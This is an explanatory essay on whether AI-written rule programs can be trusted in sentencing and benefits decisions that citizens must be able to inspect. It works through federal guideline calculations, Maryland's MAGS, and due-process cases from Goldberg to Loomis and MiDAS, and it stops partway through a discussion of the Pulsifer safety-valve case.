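# Can AI-Written Code Be Trusted in Public Decisions That Citizens Must Be Able to Inspect?

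## Legal decisions made by software, and what changes when AI writes the program

Governments have used computers to apply legal rules for decades. Tax offices calculate what people owe, benefit agencies work out who qualifies and for how much, prisons compute release dates, and in some American courts a program produces the range of sentences that a judge consults. Until recently, human programmers wrote all of this software. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can produce prose and code, can now do much of that work. This raises the questions of whether the program gives the answer the law requires and whether the people whose money or liberty depends on it can check that it does. Sentencing guidelines make a good test case because their rules are detailed and public, most of the work is arithmetic, and a mistake can add years to someone's sentence.

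### Rule programs, risk scores and deciding models

A program begins as source code, the text that programmers write and read. A fragment of a sentencing calculator might look like this:

```
if maintained_drug_premises:
    level = level + 2
if meets_safety_valve:
    level = level - 2
```

The first pair of lines adds two levels to the seriousness of a drug offence if the defendant kept a building for dealing. The second pair subtracts two if the defendant meets certain conditions for leniency. Other software then translates the text into machine instructions. Hardly anyone can read those, so a person who wants to know what rule a program applies normally asks for the source code.

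Software built from lines like these is a rule program. It applies stated legal rules to facts and always gives the same answer for the same facts. Each line should correspond to a provision of law, and a lawyer can ask which one.

A risk score is a statistical estimate based on data about other people. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* (2026) describes one that every prison in England and Wales has had since 2019. It uses a prisoner's age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents he is likely to be involved in over the next year. No statute specifies how much a prisoner's age should count. COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, is another risk score. Reading such a tool's code would show how it combines the numbers, but judging whether those numbers are fair or accurate requires examining data.

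With a deciding model, an official gives a language model the facts of each case and asks it for the answer, without a separate rule program. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on federal sentencing with GPT-5, a model from 2025, which at best matched the reference offence level in 15.5% of cases. A deciding model can give reasons in fluent prose, but there is no fixed list of instructions behind the answer to inspect, and the model may give different answers for the same facts.

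An AI-written program is ordinary software that a language model wrote, wholly or mainly, and that runs without the model. If it applies rules, it is a rule program. Its code is text that a programmer can read and a lawyer can compare with the statute, and a defence expert can run it on a client's facts. Nobody can inspect the billions of numbers inside the model in the same way, but nobody could inspect a human programmer's thoughts either.

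The argument holds only if the model isn't used to process individual cases. A single system can combine a model with ordinary code. According to *Prisons and probation*, a page of the British government's roadmap for digital services, prisons in England and Wales now use AI to extract key information from court warrant emails so that the emails reach the right prison. If a tool like that supplied facts to a sentence calculator, the calculator's source code would show how it used those facts but reveal little about how the model had extracted them.

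### Maryland's automated guidelines

Maryland's circuit courts, which try the state's serious crimes, use a rule-based program called the Maryland Automated Guidelines System (MAGS). The Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy runs it as a web application, and the commission's *About MAGS* describes it as an imitation of the earlier paper worksheet. Montgomery County began a pilot in May 2012, and the last of the 24 jurisdictions, Baltimore City, joined in October 2019.

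A prosecutor or a parole and probation agent opens a worksheet and enters the offences and the offender's criminal record. MAGS uses these to calculate the guideline range, which is the span of sentences the guidelines recommend for that offence and record. It also produces a printable PDF of the worksheet for the hearing. After the judge decides the sentence, the judge or a designee enters it and submits the worksheet.

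MAGS compares the sentence with the range and marks whether it departs from the guidelines. This label depends partly on policy. MSCCSP's *Maryland Automated Guidelines System (MAGS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that a sentence outside the range still counts as compliant if it came from a binding plea agreement that the court accepted.

The same document sets out who may do what:

| User | Create and edit a worksheet | View it before submission | Submit it | Open it in MAGS afterwards |
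|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors, parole and probation agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Defence lawyers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Judges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commission staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and only they can edit it |

So one side of the case usually enters the facts and the other side may look at them. Defence lawyers do get a stand-alone calculator. It doesn't save any data, but a lawyer who thinks the prosecutor has scored a prior record wrongly can use it to redo the sum before the hearing and show the judge the difference. The lawyer cannot correct the worksheet, however. After it is submitted, the judge, the court clerk or the judge's designee has to email the commission, whose staff make the change and send back a revised PDF. Running the calculator also doesn't reveal its code, only its answer for each set of facts that somebody thinks to try.

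### A federal calculation, step by step

The federal sentencing guidelines work on the same principle but require much more arithmetic. Judges sentenced 61,678 defendants under them in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, writes the guidelines and usually amends them every year. The latest amendments took effect on 1 November 2026, according to the Commission's official notice, *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026), and the calculation here uses the guidelines as amended.

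The calculation starts with the statute that the defendant broke. Appendix A, an index at the back of the manual, matches the statute to a guideline for that kind of crime. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Two Offense Conduct* (2025), each guideline has a base offence level and may have "specific offense characteristics" that raise or lower it. Later chapters adjust the level for factors such as the defendant's role, the victims and obstruction of justice, and further rules combine the levels when there are several counts. Separately, the defendant's past sentences add criminal history points, which determine a category from I to VI.

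Suppose a jury convicts a man of trafficking six kilograms of cocaine. He rented a flat mainly to store and sell it. He used no violence, had no gun, led nobody, and before sentencing told prosecutors everything he knew about the offence. He has two earlier convictions, both with short sentences. Because he went to trial, this example omits the reduction for accepting responsibility that most people who plead guilty receive. The drug figures and the sentencing table come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), and the criminal history points come from its *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025).

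| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base offence level | At least 5 kg but less than 15 kg of cocaine | Level 30 |
| Premises | Maintained a place for making or distributing drugs: add 2 | Level 32 |
| Safety valve | Meets five listed conditions: subtract 2 | Level 30 |
| Criminal history | Two short prior sentences at 1 point each | 2 points, Category II |
| Sentencing table | Level 30 meets Category II | 108–135 months |

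The range is nine years to eleven years and three months. Lawyers call these conditions a "safety valve" because they also free the judge from the ten-year minimum that Congress set for this quantity of cocaine. At level 30, the table allows only imprisonment.

Each entry has a large effect on the sentencing range. Without the finding about the flat, the level drops to 28 and the range to 87–108 months. Without the safety valve, the level rises to 32 and the range to 135–168 months. Soni and colleagues point out that a three-level error can shift a range by tens of months. In this case, such an error could raise the level to 33 and the range to 151–188 months.

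A few dozen lines of code could do this sum correctly, but they could not decide whether the flat counts. Under the guideline, that depends on whether dealing was one of the defendant's primary or principal uses of the place. The court should consider whether he owned or rented it and how much he controlled what went on there. A person has to weigh these factors and enter a yes or a no before the program can do the sum.

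The range does not bind the judge. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held mandatory guidelines unconstitutional, and The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025) notes that courts have since treated them as a starting point. After calculating the range, the judge considers the broader factors in the sentencing statute and must impose a sentence that is sufficient, but no greater than necessary, to serve the statute's purposes. A starting point that is three years too high is still a serious error.

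### Where the answer can go wrong

A wrong range can come from the facts entered, the legal rule itself, the code's version of the rule, or the program the court actually runs. These errors have different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them.

The most common errors are mistakes in the facts. Somebody mistypes a drug weight or attributes another person's conviction to the defendant. In Maryland, a user who leaves in an offence that the court has merged with another gets the wrong overall range. Programs can catch some of these mistakes. MSCCSP's *What's New in MAGS 13.0* (2026) announces an alert for any offence date within 13 years of the offender's date of birth, which can catch a typing error but not a false date that looks plausible. Reading the source code will not reveal mistakes in the facts, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

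A rule can be flawed even when software applies it correctly. The federal sentencing guidelines increase the offence level for fraud according to the money lost, and until November 2026 the dollar thresholds dated from 2015. Prices had risen by 36% since then. The U.S. Sentencing Commission accepted that a given loss now reflected, to some degree, less harm and less culpability than when it set the thresholds, and raised them. A program that applied the guidelines correctly in October 2026 would still have used the old thresholds in every case. The Commission was responsible for changing them, and no programmer should have done so in its place.

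Having AI write the program most directly affects the code's version of the rule. Under the new fraud table, a loss of "more than $150,000" adds eight levels, so a loss of exactly $150,000 adds only six. A program that tests for "$150,000 or more" gets only that case wrong.

Renumbering can also cause errors. The November amendments deleted 26 specific offence characteristics that no court had applied in five years, and the remaining paragraphs moved up. The provision on drug premises went from (b)(12) to (b)(11), while (b)(12) now holds, among other things, a four-level increase for knowingly passing fentanyl off as another drug. Code that looked up the old number for the man with the flat would put him at level 32 and add 27 months to the bottom of his range. People make both kinds of mistake too, and how often language models make them needs to be measured.

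Finally, a courthouse may run a different version of the program from the one somebody checked. Suppose programmers have updated the fraud table, but one office still runs last year's copy. For a loss of $180,000, the old version adds ten levels and the new one adds eight. If the correct total is 15, a first offender should face 18–24 months, but the old copy calculates a total of 17 and prints 24–30 months. An inspector who read only the new source code would miss the error.

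A single program may also have to contain several versions of the law. Under the amended guidelines, courts use one of three tables of fines, depending on whether the offence occurred before November 2015, between then and November 2026, or later. A program with a correct formula can also display an outdated result. MSCCSP's *Maryland Automated Guidelines System (MAGS) Development and Implementation Timeline, 2012-Present* records that before July 2019, a user who deleted an offence or changed the offender's score had to open another screen and press a button to update the range.

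Frequent rule changes help explain the appeal of using AI to maintain these programs. By 5 December 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission had archived its 2025 manual and was listing another amendment for 15 March 2027. Someone has to update every calculator in use for each change. A language model could make these updates quicker and cheaper, but cheaper updates may also leave more versions in circulation for people to confuse.

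### What governments are doing with AI coding tools

Britain's Government Digital Service (2025) offered 2,500 licences for AI coding assistants across central government in a trial from November 2024 to February 2025. Public bodies took up about half of them, according to the press release *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. Developers used only 15% of the assistants' code without editing it, and official guidance told them to understand any code they developed with an assistant as well as if they had written every line.

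Those figures come from the tools of early 2025 and are weak evidence of how people work with later ones. Adoption has since spread. In January 2026 CDDO's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026) invited software teams across the public sector to take up coding assistants and offered central training and technical support. The environment department, Defra (2026), reported that in most months of the first half of the year 85% to 96% of active users accepted at least one suggestion. Its developers have begun to share "agentic" ways of working, in which the AI carries out a series of steps by itself.

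None of this shows that AI has written a program that decides anyone's case. The nearest thing to a sentencing example is the release-date calculator for prisons in England and Wales. *Calculate Release Dates* (Rhodes and Docherty, 2022) introduced it as a way to save staff time, improve accuracy and make sentences easier for prisoners to understand. The calculator is a rule-based program that directly affects people's liberty, and there is strong pressure to extend it. In a December 2025 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoners' Release* (2025), ministers responded to a run of mistaken releases by promising up to £10 million for AI and other technology to help staff avoid errors and calculate sentences accurately. In April 2026 the press release *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* announced another £4 million to automate sentence calculations, and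 by June the ministry was revising the calculator to match new sentencing legislation.

The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for that calculator, also gives its engineers AI coding tools. Under its *AI Coding Assistant Strategy*, they remain accountable for the quality and safety of the code they produce. A model could plausibly have drafted some of the calculator's recent code, but the ministry does not say so in its published accounts.

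These British documents, and those of Maryland and the U.S. Sentencing Commission, do not identify any sentencing system as AI-written. The original version of MAGS cannot have been, since it went into service about a decade before language models could write usable programs. The British figures do not rule out an AI-written sentencing calculator, because they count licences and users without tracing the code into particular programs. The Ministry of Justice lists its general-purpose AI assistants, including one that supports coding, as needing no entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's scheme for publishing details of its algorithmic tools. A prisoner therefore could not rely on those entries to find out whether AI had written the code behind his release date.

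## The due-process argument for seeing how a decision is computed

A prisoner who can't find out whether AI wrote the code that calculates his release date may also be unable to find out how the calculation works. In the United States, the main legal argument for telling him how it works is procedural due process, which requires government to give people notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest a decision before depriving them of liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment imposes this duty on the federal government, and the Fourteenth on the states.

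Someone who receives a calculated penalty or benefit can object that the facts were wrong or that the calculation applied the wrong rule. If the government hides the calculation, a person whose facts are correct can say that the result looks odd but cannot show why it is wrong. Under the due-process argument, the government therefore owes that person some access to the logic. A court that accepts this argument must still choose the form of access, which could be a printed statement of the rule, a program that anyone can run or the complete source code.

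### The constitutional tests

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged a procedure under which officials stopped payments first and offered a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court reasoned that people who qualified under the statute had a right to the money, similar to a property right, and required a hearing before the city cut anyone off. The city had to give its reasons in advance, let recipients present evidence and question witnesses against them, and have an impartial official decide the case and explain the decision. The justices were concerned about both factual mistakes and caseworkers misapplying the rules. A program that contains a faulty rule will misapply the law every time it uses that rule.

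Six years later the Court was less generous. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical condition, and he wanted a hearing of the *Goldberg* kind before the payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the justices refused and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the government owes:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
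- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost largely because the evidence consisted of medical reports, which officials could assess on paper, and because he could have a full hearing later. But the procedure already let him read his file, learn the agency's provisional reasons and answer them in writing. The case therefore gives little support to an agency that wants to save money by keeping its reasoning secret.

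For sentencing, the closest precedent is *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). The jury recommended life imprisonment, but the judge imposed death, relying partly on a confidential section of a presentence report that the defence lawyers never saw. The Supreme Court set the sentence aside. A plurality of the justices found that Gardner was denied due process because he had no chance to deny or explain the information. A Wisconsin appeal court extended this reasoning to non-capital sentences in *State v. Skaff* (1989), observing that the defendant is best placed to correct a report about himself.

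*Gardner* and *Skaff* both concerned hidden reports about a particular person. A defendant can correct a false statement about his past as soon as he reads it, but he may need an expert to find an error in a formula, which is the same for everybody. Later courts have disagreed about whether the right to see such reports extends to formulas.

### Colorado's altered rules

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, gave the argument its fullest early statement. Her main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A contractor built the engine that ran the rules, and state programmers translated the rules into tables. By April 2007 the programmers had entered more than 900 incorrect rules.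 Citron found these in the state's notes on its own corrections, so the count leaves out any mistakes that nobody had yet noticed.

Women with breast or cervical cancer lost Medicaid because one wrong rule applied income and asset limits that appeared in no state or federal law. The programmers took two years to remove it. Another rule stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to a Colorado statute. Other errors gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The error rate for food-stamp decisions rose from 2.93% before the launch to 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%. Those rates cover errors of every kind, so they don't isolate the effect of the faulty rules.

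Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's results, but still missed hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for reasons to doubt it. When caseworkers noticed a problem, they sometimes entered fictitious data to get the right result. Officials eventually published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

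She illustrates the legal difficulty with a 60-year-old woman who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps, and a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home doesn't change that. But suppose the program treats her as not homeless. The caseworker may have recorded the stay with her sister wrongly, or a programmer may have excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. Or the result may depend on whether she was a "beggar", a question that caseworkers using the Colorado program were actually asked, although no state or federal policy called for it. The system kept no record of the rules it applied in each case, so neither the woman nor her caseworker could tell which explanation was right.

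Under American law, when officials decide one person's case on its particular facts, that person can usually demand a hearing. An agency that makes a rule for everybody usually owes no individual hearings, but it must publish a draft and consider the public's comments. Citron argues that a programmer who alters a rule while coding it changes the law for everybody without either protection. The change takes effect when the software goes live, and a legislator who wanted to object would have no published draft of it to read.

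Citron argues that a programming mistake can count as a rule even if the agency never meant to adopt it, because courts look at what agencies do. She cites a federal appeal court that found an agency had in effect adopted a rule by following a supposedly non-binding policy in about 292 of 300 cases. Treating mistakes as rules makes more sense for some errors than for others. Somebody chose to ask whether applicants were beggars, and the public could usefully have commented on that choice. But the cancer rule was wrong, and a public consultation would only have delayed its correction. Citron accepts this, and argues that published source code would help outsiders find such mistakes without formal rulemaking.

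Her other contribution concerns the cost side of *Mathews*. Showing that a program is wrong may require an expert to work through its code, and a court considering one claimant's benefits will probably decide that this costs too much. Suppose the expert charges $50,000 and finds a faulty rule that costs one claimant in 20 $1,500. In a single hearing, the review can save at most $1,500. But if the program handles 10,000 cases, the rule costs 500 people a total of $750,000, and one correction can prevent the same losses in the next 10,000. The court should therefore compare the cost of the review, *F*, with *N* × *p* × *L* rather than with *L* alone, where *N* is the number of cases, *p* is the share of people affected and *L* is each affected person's loss.

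In older due-process cases, the expense of a safeguard recurred with each decision. Citron's example is *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court refused full hearings to nine pupils facing short suspensions because schools would then have had to pay for a hearing at every later suspension. An expert's review of a program, by contrast, is mostly a one-time expense. This comparison assumes that the expert finds the error and that the agency corrects it promptly, which Colorado did not always do.

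Citron asked agencies not only to publish their code but also to have each system record the facts and rules behind every step in a case. Programmers call this record an execution trace. She also said that officials who conduct hearings should learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding, and that agencies should test their software on cases written by independent policy experts. She allowed exceptions to publication where it would endanger the public, as with the no-fly list. That reason does not apply to a sentencing calculator, since the guidelines it uses are already public.

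### What happened when people challenged hidden calculations

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending on all three of the tool's scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The judge cited them anyway when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The judge then imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

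Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the tool as a trade secret, so Loomis could not see how it weighed his answers or turned them into scores. He could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). Justice Bradley (2016) wrote for the state's supreme court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that this was enough, because Loomis could check the answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. In her view, *Gardner* did not apply directly, because the judge and the defendant had the same copy of the assessment.

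The sentencing in *Gardner* was unfair because the judge had read something that the defence had not. In Wisconsin, as the Columbia Law Review note *Privatizing Sentencing* points out, the judge had no more information about the tool than Loomis did. That avoided the unfairness in *Gardner*, but neither Loomis nor the judge could check the score. A defence expert had testified that the court did not even know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

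The court barred judges from treating the score as the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. Bradley also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to include a warning that the company had withheld its method, that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, that some studies had raised questions about bias against minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The warning can lead a judge to give the score less weight, but it can't help anyone find an error in the score. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, a decision that was not a ruling on the merits.

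Schoolteachers did better in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated teachers partly by comparing their pupils' test results with a statistical prediction, and it used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. The company that produced the ratings kept its software secret from both the teachers and the district. A federal judge allowed the due-process claim to proceed because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He did not order the company to reveal anything, reasoning that if a secret method was incompatible with due process, the district should stop using it for such decisions. The district settled a few months later and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, so no court gave a final ruling.

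People whom states had assessed for care at home brought several other successful challenges. Idaho used a statistical formula in a spreadsheet to set the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. It cut many of these budgets and refused to disclose how the formula worked, calling it a trade secret. The court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* rejected that claim. Rane (2025) reports in *Position* that the formula turned out to rest on only 733 data points, after the state had discarded more than half of its data on past participants. Officials had skipped annual recalculations that they admitted were necessary, and they estimated that the formula would give 15% of people too little. The court held that the state's budget notices violated due process because people could hardly tell from them why their budgets had fallen. Idaho later settled and agreed to develop a replacement formula.

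A clearer letter would have told people in Idaho which answers had reduced their budgets, but not that the formula itself was unsound. Showing that required the data and the method, which the claimants got by suing.

In West Virginia, a federal court went further towards specifying what the state had to provide. A private contractor assessed people with severe disabilities each year and put the results through a secret formula that set their care budgets. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) describes Tara R., a 27-year-old with cerebral palsy whose budget fell from about $130,000 to about $72,000. The cut forced her to leave her family's home and eventually live in a group home. Officials who heard the appeals deferred to the formula. In 2016 the court ordered the state to stop using the formula because the state had not disclosed which factors it included or how much weight each carried,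 and so had no "ascertainable standards". The state replaced it with a table that people could look up themselves, based on their living situation and specific answers in the annual assessment.

Arkansas relied on nurses' judgement to set hours of home care until 2016, when it began using an algorithm to sort people into groups with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The litigation revealed that the software left out diabetes and handled cerebral palsy wrongly, so hundreds of people received the wrong hours. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) draws on the trial testimony of Brant Fries, who had helped develop the underlying method. A federal judge found the state's notices inadequate in 2016, and a state judge struck down the new scheme in 2018 because the agency had not followed the required rulemaking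 procedure. Together, the rulings come close to Citron's two complaints about hidden software, which are that it can keep people from learning the reasons for a decision and keep the public from having a say.

In Michigan, the hidden calculation led to accusations of fraud. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. The system sometimes spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who had worked for a few weeks and then lost the job appeared to have concealed income. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. It then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. The state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer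 had made alone and concluded that about 93% were wrong. Michigan's supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that victims could sue the state for damages under the state constitution's due-process clause, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Publishing the MiDAS source code in 2013 might have led an outsider to notice the mistake about quarterly earnings, but it would not have helped a claimant who never saw the questionnaire. That claimant needed a letter that reached them, a stated reason, and a person who would look at their answer.

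The claimants in these benefits cases had two advantages over Loomis. The computer's result largely determined what they received or owed, whereas his judge could point to other reasons for the sentence. Medicaid law also helped them. As Bloch-Wehba explains, federal regulations require notices to state specific reasons for a cut, and Congress required the method behind certain care budgets to be open to public inspection. A defendant challenging a sentencing program can make the constitutional argument but cannot rely on those provisions. None of these courts held that the Constitution entitles everyone affected by a program to its source code.

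### Advisory results, human judges and accuracy

Two Supreme Court decisions on wrongly calculated sentencing ranges make it hard to accept that, because a program only advises and the judge decides, a mistake in the program's output need not be a mistake in the sentence. The Wisconsin court's reasoning suggests this objection, which would apply even more widely to sentencing guidelines.

In *Molina-Martinez v. United States* (2016), a probation officer put the defendant in criminal history category VI when he belonged in V. This raised his sentencing range from 70–87 months to 77–96, and the judge gave him 77. The Court held that showing the judge used too high a range is usually enough to establish a reasonable probability that the sentence would otherwise have been lower. *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018) involved the same two ranges and a sentence of 78 months. The Court held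 that an appeal court should ordinarily correct a plain error of this kind even if the defence lawyer failed to object at the time. Both sentences fell within the correct range, but the justices still regarded the error as serious because judges start from the calculated range and adjust from there.

*Rosales-Mireles* also shows that checking the inputs may not be enough to protect a defendant. The probation officer counted one of the defendant's real convictions twice. If a program had made the same mistake and printed only a list of convictions and a sentencing range, every fact on the list would have been true. Similarly, Loomis could confirm that the police had arrested him 12 times but could not find out how COMPAS used that number.

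These decisions don't fully apply to risk scores. Federal law requires the judge to calculate the guideline range and start from it, while a risk score has no such status. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But this objection doesn't apply to programs that calculate guideline ranges.

Human judges are opaque too, and American courts generally refuse even to question decision-makers about their private reasoning. Defenders of automated systems can fairly say this to anyone who demands a complete explanation of a sentence, but the argument is much weaker for the guideline calculation, which humans already have to show. In federal cases, a probation officer sets out the offence level, the criminal history and the resulting range in a presentence report, and both sides normally receive it at least 35 days before sentencing so that they can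 object. To give the defendant as much information as the officer does, a program would have to print every step of the calculation, not just the final range, and it could do so more consistently.

The comparison with people also leaves out scale. A tired probation officer may count one man's conviction twice, but a program with the same mistake in its code will do it to every defendant with the same kind of record until somebody notices. Each judge will see a result that matches the program's earlier ones.

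Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, reject a third defence of secrecy in criminal justice, that it allows greater accuracy because the best systems are too complicated for anyone to understand. They use "black box" for a system that is too complex to understand or that its developers conceal, and "glass box" for one that people can fully interpret. Criminal records contain many errors and may reflect existing racial and economic disparities. If the model is interpretable, a lawyer can notice that a prediction depends on an arrest that never happened, an error that would go unseen in a black box. Garrett and Rudin conclude that interpretable models can be more accurate, and that the government should have to justify using anything else.

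Rudin and other computer scientists had earlier produced evidence for this by training a model on the Florida records that journalists had used to examine COMPAS. The model was a handful of if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences that anyone could apply by hand, and it predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Rane is less optimistic about interpretable models in general, and observes that people have kept choosing deep neural networks because they perform better. Both can be right, because networks have a large advantage with images and language, where there are no obvious factors to list, but a much smaller one with a short table of ages and convictions.

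A rule program does not have to trade transparency for accuracy. The guidelines prescribe the correct answer, and hiding the code that adds 30, 2 and minus 2 cannot make the total more accurate. Secrecy may serve a commercial purpose by protecting a company's investment in the software.

### How much access the argument supports

Consider again the man who stored cocaine in his flat, and suppose his program looks up the drug-premises rule under its old number and prints 135–168 months instead of 108–135. If he receives only the range, he has no particular reason to object. If he also receives a list of the steps, his lawyer can see an increase of four levels for the flat, look up the guideline and find that it should be two. She can then redo the sum and show the judge the correct range without reading any code.

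She would have to do the sum independently, however. A stand-alone calculator like Maryland's would not help if it contained the same faulty rule as the court's program, because both would give the same wrong answer. Running a program again tests the inputs, but to test the rule someone must work from the published guideline, by hand or with different software. They also need to know which version of the program produced the result. Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, propose keeping a snapshot of the algorithm and its input data whenever a court uses an AI risk assessment. This would also help with an ordinary calculator whose rules change every November.

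For the individual, due process therefore supports a right to the rule, the facts and enough of the intermediate steps to recompute the result. This fits the outcomes of the two court cases, neither of which required anyone to publish source code. West Virginia met its obligation to have ascertainable standards by adopting a public table, and Houston's settlement depended on whether teachers could verify their scores.

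An AI-written rule program can easily meet this requirement, because a program can print its steps no matter who or what wrote it. The requirement is much harder to meet when a model makes the decision itself. Rane argues that even the creators of the largest models cannot reliably explain why one produced a particular answer, and that governments should therefore not use them for decisions that require due process. A model can write out a plausible list of steps, but the list may not describe what produced its answer. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one American state agency has described its benefits system as having "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. A claimant who lost money under such a system could compare the result with the statute, but might find no written version of the rule the system had followed.

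Source code is necessary in two situations. In the first, no public rule exists apart from the program, as with the formulas in Idaho and West Virginia before the lawsuits. The state can either publish an equivalent rule and follow it or disclose the program. In the second, the published rule and the program's result disagree and the agency can't explain why. Reading the correct Medicaid rules in the statute books would not have explained the results to Colorado's claimants, because the program was applying different rules. An expert with the code could have found the limits on cancer patients and told the state which line to change. However, Kroll and colleagues caution in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosed code does not always reveal how a system behaves.

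Citron's argument about rulemaking supports the broader claim that if code settles what the law means for thousands of people, the public has a reason to read it before anyone has suffered a loss, just as it can read a regulation. American courts have not recognized a constitutional right to read such code. Spain's supreme court came closer in 2025, on different legal grounds, when it ordered the government to give a transparency group the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for an electricity discount.

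## How legal text becomes code, and where interpretation enters

Code can settle what a law means because legal texts rarely contain everything a program needs. The program's writer, who may be a civil servant, a contractor or a language model, has to supply the rest. The resulting translation of a legal provision into precise logic or code is called a formalisation. To make one, the writer chooses the legal sources in force, names the facts, fixes the logical structure, ranks the exceptions, and sets the dates and rounding rules. Any of these steps can decide a legal question, even when it looks purely technical.

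### The steps of translation

To encode the safety valve, the federal provision that spared the man with the cocaine flat a ten-year minimum sentence, a programmer first has to find the version in force. Until 2018, nobody with more than one criminal history point could use it. The First Step Act of that year relaxed the condition, and the new text relies on the sentencing guidelines for the meaning of its terms, so the programmer needs those as well. The programmer also needs court rulings, because federal appeal courts disagreed about who qualified under the new text until the U.S. Supreme Court resolved the dispute in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Before that ruling, an accurate calculator would have given some defendants opposite answers in Florida and Texas.

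Next, the writer names the facts that users will enter. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models translate the customer complaint rules in an Australian telecommunications code into formal logic. One formalisation contained a fact called "compliedWithClauseC", and the researchers objected that it was unclear which clause the name referred to.

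The choice of facts can also change who makes a decision. For the man's flat, a program could have a single box for "maintained drug premises" and leave the judge to weigh the evidence. Or it could have separate boxes for whether he rented the place, how far he controlled it and how often he dealt there, and calculate the answer. With separate boxes, whoever wrote the formula has done the weighing, and the judge only fills in the form. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) reports that when Nguyen and colleagues used AI agents to formalise the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, most failures came from choices about how abstractly to describe things, and logical errors were less common.

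The code has to connect the facts with "and", "or" and "not". Horner and colleagues report cases in which models joined conditions with "and" where the legal text required "or". With that error, a supplier that needed to meet only one of several conditions would have to meet them all.

Exceptions need a ranking. Under the Australian code, a supplier may not close a complaint unless, for example, the customer consents. In simplified form, that takes two rules:

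```
complaint                          =>  must not close
complaint and customer_consents    =>  may close
```

When a customer consents, both rules apply and conflict, so the formalisation must also record that the permission prevails. Lawyers usually infer this from a word such as "unless", or from the context, without thinking about it. One of the formalisations that Horner and colleagues examined listed the permissions but left out the general prohibition, so although every rule in it was correct, none forbade a supplier to close a complaint.

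Finally, dates and fractions can require interpretation. Under the federal guidelines, an old conviction normally stops counting after 10 or 15 years, depending on the length of the sentence. The programmer has to find out which two events to measure between, since a few weeks can change someone's criminal history category. Fractions arise when a rule takes a third off a prisoner's sentence. A third of 1,283 days is 427⅔ days, but prisoners are released on whole days, so the programmer has to choose how to round if the law has no rule for it.

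Translating law into code by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports from large projects that an experienced coder gets through only four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether older models, such as GPT-4o and o3, could speed this up. A model can code the same number of pages in minutes, but it has to make all the same interpretive choices as a human coder.

### One "and" in the safety valve

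Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty in 2020 to distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine and faced a minimum of 15 years in prison. The safety valve has five conditions, and he and the government disagreed about the one concerning his criminal record. The court must find that the defendant does not have:

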